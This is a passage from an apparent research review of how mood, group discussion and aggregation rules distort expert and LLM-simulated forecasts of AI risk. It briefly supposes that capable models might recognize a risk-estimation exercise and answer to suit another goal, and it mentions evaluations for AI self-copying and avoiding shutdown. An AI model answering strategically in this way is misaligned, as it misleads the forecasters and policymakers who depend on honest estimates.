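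The even networks did well because people with more accurate first answers tended to change them less. A simple model shows why this matters. Let xᵢ be expert i's first answer and m the average that everyone sees. Let aᵢ be how firmly she holds on to her answer, from 0 (she adopts the average) to 1 (she doesn't move). Her new answer is aᵢxᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)m, and the average over the whole group changes by

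new average − old average = covariance of a and x.

If everyone is equally stubborn, the covariance is zero and the average doesn't change. If people with high answers are more stubborn than people with low ones, the average rises. Discussion therefore improves the average when knowledge makes people stubborn, as it did with the candies, but moves a panel toward its most frightened members when fear does. Nobody knows which is more common among AI experts.

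Suppose five experts give extinction a 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 20% chance, for an average of 6%. If each sees the average and moves halfway toward it, the average stays at 6%, but the median doubles from 2% to 4%. If the expert at 20% doesn't move while the others go halfway, the average rises to 7.4%. These changes happen without anyone offering evidence. The median rises because the average was well above most of the experts' estimates. Estimates of AI risk are often this lopsided, so a facilitator may raise the typical answer just by reporting the average.

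### Can fear spread through a group?

Moods pass between people. In an experiment Sigal Barsade published in 2002, an actor joined small groups of business students dividing up a bonus fund, and the mood he acted out spread to the others. In 2014, Adam Kramer and colleagues reported that when Facebook hid some emotional posts from almost 700,000 users, the emotional tone of the users' own posts shifted very slightly. Participants in these studies didn't estimate probabilities, so the results show that a panelist could catch a colleague's anxiety, but not that the anxiety would change her forecast.

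In a 2018 experiment, Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills gave people balanced information about either a high-dread or a low-dread topic and had them pass it on in writing along a chain. The messages contained more negative statements the further they went along the chain, especially on the high-dread topic, and people who received more negative messages saw more risk. Showing some participants the original balanced text again did not correct the bias, but people who knew more about the topic were less affected, which is encouraging for expert panels. Delphi and IDEA also give everyone the same briefing at the start, so nobody has to rely on a version passed along by colleagues.

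Discussion can also make groups more extreme without spreading a mood. In the early 1960s, James Stoner asked people how likely success would have to be before they would recommend a risky option, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. After discussion, groups accepted lower chances of success than their members had accepted on average beforehand. Later researchers found that initially cautious groups tend to become more cautious. This tendency to move further in the direction a group already leans is called group polarization.

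One explanation is that group members mostly hear arguments for the side that most of them already favor. If so, eight AI safety researchers would probably come out of a discussion more worried, and eight engineers from an AI company less worried, even if everybody stayed calm. But Stoner's participants stated how much risk they would accept, and a group could polarize on that question while agreeing about how likely a disaster is.

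Discussion has also helped forecasters. In the geopolitical tournaments that first identified superforecasters, people who worked in teams were more accurate than people who worked alone. Most of the questions resolved within a year, so team members could learn whose arguments had turned out badly, which members of a panel on human extinction cannot do.

### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT is the largest test of whether discussion changes experts' estimates of AI risk. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, participants also saw the forecasts and arguments of another mixed team. They could revise their answers throughout. *The Returns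 to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts, says participants debated 59 questions about long-run risks, typically for dozens of hours.

The order of the stages gave each side time to polarize, or at least to become attached to its position, because participants spent the second stage among people like themselves before meeting the other side.

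Organizers could pay for accuracy on questions about the next few years, but not on questions about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute tried paying bonuses on the 2100 questions to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Participants therefore had a financial reason to change others' minds and to find out what they thought.

The discussions changed very few minds. The median estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 ended at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, and those for a catastrophe ended at 20% and 9%. The gap in percentage points was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. Even the most active participants mostly kept their views, so the result wasn't just due to people who rarely logged in.

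Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they would not soon be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and also overestimated how much long-run AI risk others would forecast.

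Fear could also explain this pattern, since it would have more room to influence answers that nobody can check. But the pattern would look the same if the worried participants had a theory that AI becomes dangerous only after 2030. Their overestimates of other people's worry might come from spending time mostly with people who are also worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear weapons. Gloom could be raising estimates of unrelated dangers, as in Johnson and Tversky's study, but so could a reasoned belief that governments handle new dangers badly.

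Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one wrote that comment threads had never changed his mind the way conversations had, and that he had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the details. He felt no connection to his team, "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Anonymity reduces the influence of status, but it may also make people less motivated to understand each other's arguments.

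More agreement would not necessarily have meant better forecasts, either. The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions that have since resolved, so it wasn't obvious which group should have changed its forecasts.

### Eight weeks with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and much more contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

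This design removed several of the XPT's problems. The skeptics read a set of essays on AI risk before the discussions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in on the online forum when an exchange became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In follow-up surveys, both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well.

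The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about 20% in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds. The skeptics didn't clearly move toward the concerned group, because their median rose while their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to events outside the project, saying that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. That was a good reason to lower a forecast, but it was also a relief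 to anyone who had been afraid, and the participants' explanations can't show how much the reason and the relief each contributed.

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Yet the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

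Most of the disagreement concerned events after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned gave 40%. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

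For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when they have learned something. That would be sensible, but it also means that if a few respected members of a community panicked, others might treat their panic as evidence. Collecting estimates privately in a panel can't prevent this when the influence happens outside the panel, over years.

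### Why disagreement doesn't reveal emotion

Karger and colleagues write that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesian agents, who update their beliefs on evidence by the rules of probability. But even Bayesians need not converge quickly if they start far apart. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned researcher at 25% both decide that a new argument is twice as likely to look convincing if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Both double their odds, which moves the skeptic to about 0.2% and the researcher to 40%. They agree about how strong the argument is, but the gap between them stays the same in log-odds and grows much wider in percentage points.

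Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't show that one side is frightened or the other complacent. A panel can also converge because everyone shares the same fear, so agreement doesn't rule out the influence of emotion. To test whether discussion spreads feelings, researchers would have to manipulate those feelings, for instance by making some panelists anxious before the meeting and comparing their groups' final estimates with those of other groups. Neither the XPT nor the adversarial collaboration tried this.

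### Cybersecurity experts and the IDEA protocol

In a pilot study, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, applied the IDEA protocol to the more concrete question of how much an AI model would help criminals create working malware. They told the experts that a group of criminals without AI had a 25% chance of success, then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, one at a time in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

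The researchers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The experts worked in two groups for two hours. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read and give a private estimate, five minutes to see the others' answers and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to revise.

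The published answers show how each expert's estimate changed after discussion. On the easiest task, one expert in Group B first said 75%, while the other six gave between 25% and 35%. After the discussion he said 30%, and everybody was between 25.5% and 30%. The average fell from 35% to 28%, almost entirely because he changed his answer. He had probably misread the question, in which case the procedure worked well. But his first answer on the next task was 25.1%, the lowest of all, as we might also expect from someone who didn't want to stand out again.

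On that second task, Group A's answers ranged from 35% to 45% after discussion, and Group B's from 27% to 28%. Murray and colleagues say the groups had converged on different arguments. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard technical problems would help the many criminals who lack skills. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about real attacks, which are messier. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the groups' final averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks.

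The individual answers only partly support the idea that the two groups talked themselves into opposite views. On the second task, the groups' private estimates were already about 16 points apart, and discussion reduced the gap to about 14. Their members may have differed from the start, or the first discussion may already have shaped how they thought about the second task. Social influence seems a better explanation for Group A's fourth task. Its members first said 40%, 55% and 60%, and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. The average rose from 52% to 58%, mainly because the expert with the lowest estimate moved toward the others. With so few people, any of this could be chance. Even so, an organizer should run at least two separate groups, because a single group would have reported much less uncertainty.

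A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), gave the experts more time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks. The experts worked on their own schedules, met once online in a discussion led by superforecasters, and then revised their answers alone. They gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits.

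Lorenz and Fritz reanalyzed the answers and reported that a measure of the spread within the panel fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55, so most of the disagreement remained. Panelists disagreed most about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, and less about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts were just as sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. In a discussion, they would tend to move the others toward their views, whether or not they were right.

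These studies provide little direct evidence about dread. A ransomware attack frightens its victim, but the experts had a baseline, a technical description and a narrow question, so their feelings could influence their answers less than on a question about extinction. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to extend the approach to biological weapons and to loss of control over AI, but nobody can supply a baseline for loss of control like the 25% in the pilot.

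### Panels simulated by language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Each model plays a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence officer, and revises its estimate after another model summarizes the panel's answers.

Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other systems' scores. The test used a single round without feedback. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically off by about five percentage points and correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Without the names and descriptions of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates were little better than noise, so the panels were using the evidence they received. However, the panels'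 plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The simulated panels also came fairly close to human ones. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's average differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points, much less than the gap between the two human groups. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues used a different model, whose probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average but whose estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Matching human experts is a weak test because a model could reproduce their errors, including any that come from fear in the texts it was trained on.

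One of these panels is an unusually clear case of discussion spreading an error. A question in the ransomware study was about the average ransom among victims who pay. The briefing gave this as $550,000 before AI, and also gave the share of victims who pay, 30%. Four of the five panelists simulated by Opus 4.1 mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth understood the question and answered $575,000, but dropped to $275,000 after the summary pointed out that one estimate was much higher than the rest, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panelist who read the question correctly kept its answer and correctly guessed why the others were lower. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000.

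Support for the right answer fell because the summary reported numbers and the majority was wrong. No fear was involved, and the language models had no reputation to protect. A human Delphi panel runs the same risk, and its organizers would find it harder to notice because people rarely write that they changed their answers to be closer to the group. In the ransomware study, the human experts' answers moved closer together, but fewer than 1% of their explanations mentioned the panel's average or feedback.

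Feedback also hides how uncertain a simulated panel is. The spread within the Opus 4.1 panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19 between rounds, a much steeper drop than among the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and disagreement between models.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, that AI systems would be estimating the dangers of systems like themselves. As models become more capable, they might recognize such an exercise and give answers that suit some other goal. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate panel of models. A simulated panel's estimates for catastrophes that have never happened can't be tested against true values, so its accuracy on hacking benchmarks is about as informative as a human expert's score on seed questions.

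## Which way of combining answers resists distortion?

Organizers of a survey or panel usually want to combine the experts' answers into one number. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2%, and the 50% answer contributes 10 percentage points of that. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping one answer from each end here gives 5.3%.

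The geometric mean of odds takes more work. To combine n forecasts, organizers convert each one into odds (5% becomes 1 to 19), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the forecasts in log-odds. For the five experts,

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.036,

which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%.

Organizers can also extremize a combined forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%. One common way is to multiply its log-odds by a number d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, the 3.5% becomes 0.7%. The same five experts' answers can therefore produce a headline figure of 0.7% or 13.2%, depending only on the rule used to combine them.

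### One frightened expert or a frightened panel

Suppose the expert who said 50% was having a terrible week and would have said 20% if calm. Or suppose the whole panel had read the same alarming but uninformative story, which doubled everyone's odds. The table shows how each change affects the combined forecast.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer falls to 20% | Everyone's odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
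| Mean | 13.2% | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (d = 1.5) | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Robust rules such as the median and the trimmed mean limit how much one person's distortion can change the combined answer, but they don't remove a distortion that everyone shares. When one expert calms down, the mean falls by almost half, while the median and the trimmed mean stay the same. When everyone is alarmed, every rule gives a much higher answer.

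If all the experts learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of their odds doubles too, just as a single rational person's odds would. Many theorists like this property. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show that under certain assumptions this kind of averaging gives the same answer as a Bayesian who updates on the experts' opinions. But the combined odds also double when fright, rather than evidence, doubles every expert's odds, so the method does nothing to reduce the effect of shared alarm.

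The geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to very low answers. If the expert at 0.1% finds the subject silly and answers 0.001% instead, the geometric mean falls from 3.5% to 1.4%, while the mean and median barely change. If he answers 0%, the geometric mean falls to zero whatever the other four answer. An organizer who worries about dismissive answers as well as dread has good reason to prefer the median.

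But how well the median resists alarm depends on which experts are alarmed. If alarm doubles the odds given by only the two most worried experts, the median stays at 5%. If it instead doubles the odds given by the experts at 1% and 5%, the median rises to 9.5%, as much as if everyone had been alarmed. The median also discards good information along with bad. If the expert at 50% has seen test results that the others haven't, she should have a lot of influence, but the median would be the same if she had said 6%.

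### Why random moods don't always cancel out

When probabilities are small, private moods can raise the mean answer even in a large survey with as many cheerful respondents as gloomy ones. Suppose everyone would give catastrophe a 1% chance in a neutral mood. On the day of the survey, a third are gloomy and give five times the odds (4.8%), a third are cheerful and give a fifth of the odds (0.2%), and the rest answer 1%. The median and the geometric mean of odds are still 1%, but the mean is 2%, and inviting more people wouldn't correct it.

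Random error tends to push the average of probability estimates toward 50%, because the probability scale is compressed at both ends. An answer of 1%, for example, has plenty of room to rise but almost none to fall. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe this effect in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Random error doesn't push the median this way or, arguably, the average of the log-odds.

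This may explain part of the gap between ESPAI's mean and median on the extinction question. But a minority of sincere, well-informed pessimists would produce the same gap, and the answers alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Bias, information and noise

Researchers need forecasts of many events with known outcomes to find out which kinds of error a method reduces. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters' performance into the three parts named in its title and illustrates them with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster predicts the chance of two heads.

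With no information, she should always say 25%. If she learns the first flip, she will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts now vary with the outcome, and this useful variation is information. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36% instead of 25%, and that consistent overestimate is bias. If someone tells her the result of an unrelated flip and she thinks it was the first one, she will again say either 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

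The full model gives each event a hidden score Z*, the sum of everything that bears on it, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has her own score Z, which is her imperfect reading of Z*. The three parts are then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*,
information = covariance of Z and Z*,
noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

The forecaster turns her score into a probability as if she had no bias or noise, because she isn't aware of them. Nobody can observe the scores, so Satopää and colleagues estimate bias, information and noise from the forecasts and outcomes of many events. Roughly, forecasts that are too high on average indicate bias, differences between forecasts that track the outcomes indicate information, and differences that don't track them indicate noise.

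They applied the model to the geopolitical tournaments of 2011 to 2015 that first identified superforecasters. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The organizers randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to teams, and each year they put the most accurate 2% in elite teams. The table shows how much each step reduced the comparison group's Brier score 30 days before the answer was known, and through which part.

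| Step | Through less noise | Through less bias | Through more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Selecting superforecasters, compared with ordinary trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

All three steps reduced noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, perhaps because the organizers had warned teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. The estimated reduction in bias for superforecasters is larger but much less certain, with only a 73% probability that they were less biased than the ordinary teams. Most surprisingly, training worked almost entirely by making people's answers less erratic, although its designers meant it to correct biases such as neglecting base rates.

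In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used the same model to study rules for combining forecasts. Taking the mean of untrained people's forecasts improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Trimming removed most of the added bias. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log-odds avoided nearly all of it, but left the bias that the forecasters already had. As in the example of the five experts, a good average cancels each forecaster's own random errors but keeps whatever the forecasters share.

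In this model, a passing mood that affects one expert would count as noise, and a dread that raises everyone's estimates on every question would count as bias. Forecasters can also share noise. If one misleading headline raises all forecasts about Serbia and another lowers all forecasts about Syria, the errors may cancel over a hundred questions, but averaging people's answers to either question won't remove them. An AI catastrophe is a single event, and Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in forecasts of one event "arguably impossible", so the model can't show how much of ESPAI's 5% is noise or bias.

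The tournament questions in that analysis also stayed open for at most 180 days. Training that steadies forecasts of next month's events might help someone who has feared AI for ten years less.

### Asking the same person again

If an expert's mood changes from day to day, the average of her answers from several days should contain less of it than any one answer. A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose each answer contains an error that everyone shares (m), a lasting personal lean that differs between experts, and a passing error that differs each time. Let L be the variance of the leans and V the variance of the passing errors. If n experts each answer t times, the expected squared error of the average is

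m² + (L + V/t)/n.

Asking each expert more often reduces only the passing errors. Adding experts reduces those errors and the effect of personal leans, but neither method reduces the shared error, m.

The best evidence on the relative size of L and V comes from a Dutch casino chain. For seven weeks in each of three years, visitors could guess the number of objects in a transparent container, with a €100,000 prize shared by those who came closest. Van Dolder and van den Assem analyzed almost 1.2 million of these guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018). About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once, and the average of their first two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

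Averaging two guesses from the same person reduced the squared error, compared with a typical single guess, by 16–18% when the person entered both at the same time and by about 30% when more than five weeks separated them. However, people chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

Asking other people helped much more than asking the same person again. Even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only about as accurate as the average of two people's guesses. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that personal leans varied about twice as much as passing errors. If the same were true of an AI panel, asking every expert five times would remove about 27% of the error that experts don't share. Recruiting 36% more experts and asking each once would do just as well. Repeated questions therefore make most sense when suitable experts are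 scarce.

In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) ran a preregistered experiment to test whether averaging a person's two guesses helps more when time passes between them. Students answered eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group of 471 guessed again immediately, and another group of 140 guessed again three weeks later. In both groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The improvement over the first guess was almost the same in both groups. Only the improvement over the second guess, which was less accurate than the first, was larger after the delay.

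In *Repeated judgment sampling*, Müller-Trede (2011) found that averaging a person's repeated answers to the same question improved accuracy for questions about years and percentages, but not for general numerical questions. AI surveys also ask for years and percentages, though his questions had factual answers. When he asked people to give a final answer based on their first two, most didn't consistently average them, so organizers would do better to calculate the average themselves.

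None of these studies measured mood. The passing errors could come from forgetting, recalling different facts or carelessness, and mood may account for only a small part of them. A low mood can also last for weeks, in which case it would affect answers from Monday and Thursday in much the same way. Longer gaps would help with that, but in AI surveys real news arrives in the meantime, so an expert's estimate from March may be out of date by June for good reasons. Guesses about the number of objects in a container don't have this problem, because the number stays the same.

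### Combining timelines

Organizers can average timeline forecasts in two ways. Suppose one expert is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and another is sure it will arrive between 2070 and 2080. Each thinks every date within their decade is equally likely.

Suppose one expert is certain AI will arrive in the 2030s, another is certain it will arrive in the 2070s, and each considers every year of their decade equally likely. Averaging their distributions means averaging, for each year, the probabilities that AI will have arrived by then. The result is a 50% chance of arrival in each of the two decades, with a 10% date of 2032 and a 90% date of 2078. Averaging their quantiles means averaging the dates they give for each probability. Their 10% dates, 2031 and 2071, average 2051, and their 90% dates average 2059. When experts disagree this much, averaging quantiles produces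 a confident forecast of arrival in the 2050s, which both experts consider impossible.

Averaging dates also gives extreme answers unlimited influence. In a group of 1,000, one person can change the average probability for a given year by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but someone who answers a million years can add a thousand years to the average date. When ESPAI asked for the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70, but extreme answers pulled the mean up to about 784,000.

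Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 ESPAI data to find out how much such choices matter. AI Impacts had fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with only two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three answers. Such a curve usually can't pass through all three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined results barely changed, though we might expect errors like this to move a date as distant as 2116 considerably. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Two other choices mattered much more. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations, whose answers differ by decades, and he took the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

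| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His version of the earlier method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The headline year moved to 2073 mainly because he merged the two questions. The switch from mean to median mostly affected the early and late dates. For years soon after the survey, most respondents gave low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which raised the mean above the median. For distant years, a skeptical minority lowered the mean. The median therefore gives a later 20% date and an earlier 80% date, which makes the forecast more confident.

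This matters if excitement affects only some respondents. Suppose a product launch leads a tenth of them to raise their estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 5% to 90%. The mean rises by 8.5 points, while the median hardly changes. But the median would also hardly change if that tenth had understood the launch better than everyone else. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it largely because it gives the same result whether he combines probabilities or dates.

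He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. Replacing these with less extreme values makes the calculation possible, but the result depends heavily on the values chosen. To get roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean, he had to treat every probability below about 10% as 10% and every one above about 90% as 90%. That would be an odd choice for a survey that asks half its respondents about 10% and 90%.

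### Should a combined forecast be more extreme?

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two experts each see a separate clue that triples the odds. Each says 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had seen both clues would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%. Extremizing the average with d = 2 also gives 90%.

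The same adjustment gives a badly wrong answer when the event is rare. Suppose the starting chance is 1% and each of the two experts again sees a separate clue that triples the odds. Each says 2.9%, and the right combined answer is 8.3%. Extremizing away from 50% with d = 2 gives 0.09%, far below the starting chance, even though both clues made the event more likely.

*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, by Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues, therefore recommends pushing the average away from the base rate (how often such events happen) rather than from 50%. In the example, this gives the correct 8.3%. The paper also describes cases where the average should become less extreme.

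Nobody knows the base rate for an AI catastrophe. If organizers took it to be 1%, extremizing the five experts' 3.5% with d = 1.5 would raise the estimate to 6.3%. If they pushed away from 50% instead, the estimate would fall to 0.7%. The choice of starting point alone would change the result ninefold.

They would also have no good way to choose d. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, treat extremizing as an adjustment made after the forecasts are in. Forecasters usually set its size by checking what worked on past questions. There are no past questions about AI catastrophe to check against, and a value that worked for elections and treaties might not work for questions about extinction.

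AI experts also share much of their evidence. If both experts in the example had seen the same clue, the right answer would have been 2.9%, with no adjustment. Extremizing also amplifies shared feelings. It multiplies a shared shift in log-odds by d, so when d is 1.5, an alarm that doubles everyone's odds multiplies the combined odds by about 2.8. For estimates of catastrophe, organizers should leave the combined forecast as it is.

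### Reporting the whole spread

Since reasonable rules give such different answers, organizers can show the individual forecasts as well as a summary. For the five experts, they could report a median of 5%, with the middle half of answers between 1% and 10% and a full range from 0.1% to 50%. Readers would know that some experts are barely concerned and that one thinks catastrophe is as likely as not.

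Earlier ESPAI charts included a 95% confidence band around the mean. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it is narrow because the survey is large. A casual reader might take it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of forecasts. By his analysis, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048. Some of this range comes from differences in how the survey framed the question, so it overstates how much the experts disagree.

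A spread can also show that no single number is a fair summary. Adamczewski plotted the chance of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 and found one large group of forecasts near 0% and another near 100%, so an average near the middle would describe almost nobody's view.

Journalists and researchers will still want one number, and they tend to pick it selectively. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which was for automating tasks. He suggests giving two points on the distribution instead, for example that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is nearly as brief as giving a single year and much harder to mistake for a precise prediction.

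Reporting the spread of answers doesn't reveal a distortion that all the experts share. If alarm doubles the five experts' odds, the middle half of their answers moves from 1–10% to 2–18%. That range is as wide in log-odds as before, so readers would see the same amount of disagreement around a median that had nearly doubled.

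## How could an AI survey be designed and tested to limit these effects?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, sort the biases that affect expert panels by how easily an analyst can correct them. Neglect of base rates is easy to correct, because experts usually accept the logic once someone shows it to them. They class affect as a motivational bias, meaning that wanting or fearing an outcome influences how someone judges it, and they consider all motivational biases hard to correct. They also consider availability, anchoring and overconfidence hard to correct.

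They suggest three remedies for affect: avoiding loaded descriptions, cross-checking answers with a different elicitation method, and using several experts with different points of view. All three change the survey itself. Organizers can also try to change how respondents think, often by adding only a sentence or two, but this has had mixed results.

### Remedies for the individual

The most direct remedy is to tell people where their mood comes from. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) describe a laboratory experiment in which they had students sit in a small soundproof room, write in detail about a happy or sad event in their lives, and then rate their satisfaction with life. They had told some students that the room made people feel tense and depressed. Sad memories lowered satisfaction much less among these students, who could blame the room for how they felt.

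The explanation made no such difference to happy students. If AI experts react the same way, a reminder about mood would correct gloomy experts' answers but not cheerful ones', which would push the survey's average toward optimism.

The evidence is also old, and the weather study has not held up. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the study's effect of 1.7 points on a 10-point scale was larger than the gap in satisfaction between recently married and recently widowed people. He doesn't think this refutes the theory that people use their moods as information, but an effect that large should make us cautious about the laboratory result too.

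Reminders may also fail with the people who need them most. According to *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998), people who are usually calm gave lower risk estimates when they attributed their anxiety to an irrelevant source, but people who are usually anxious did not. Usually anxious people seem more likely to treat the feeling as informative. The reminder worked for both groups when the researchers led them to believe they should judge by facts rather than feelings. An AI survey could therefore remind respondents that a bad day can affect a forecast and also ask them to base their answers on facts about AI.

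Warning respondents about the influence of emotion is not enough. *Emotions and Decision Making*, a review manuscript by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, describes an experiment in which disgust made people get rid of their possessions even after they had been directly warned about this effect. Telling people to suppress an emotion can intensify it. Paying them for good decisions doesn't reliably help either, so LEAP's prizes for accuracy may encourage careful work without removing the influence of a bad mood.

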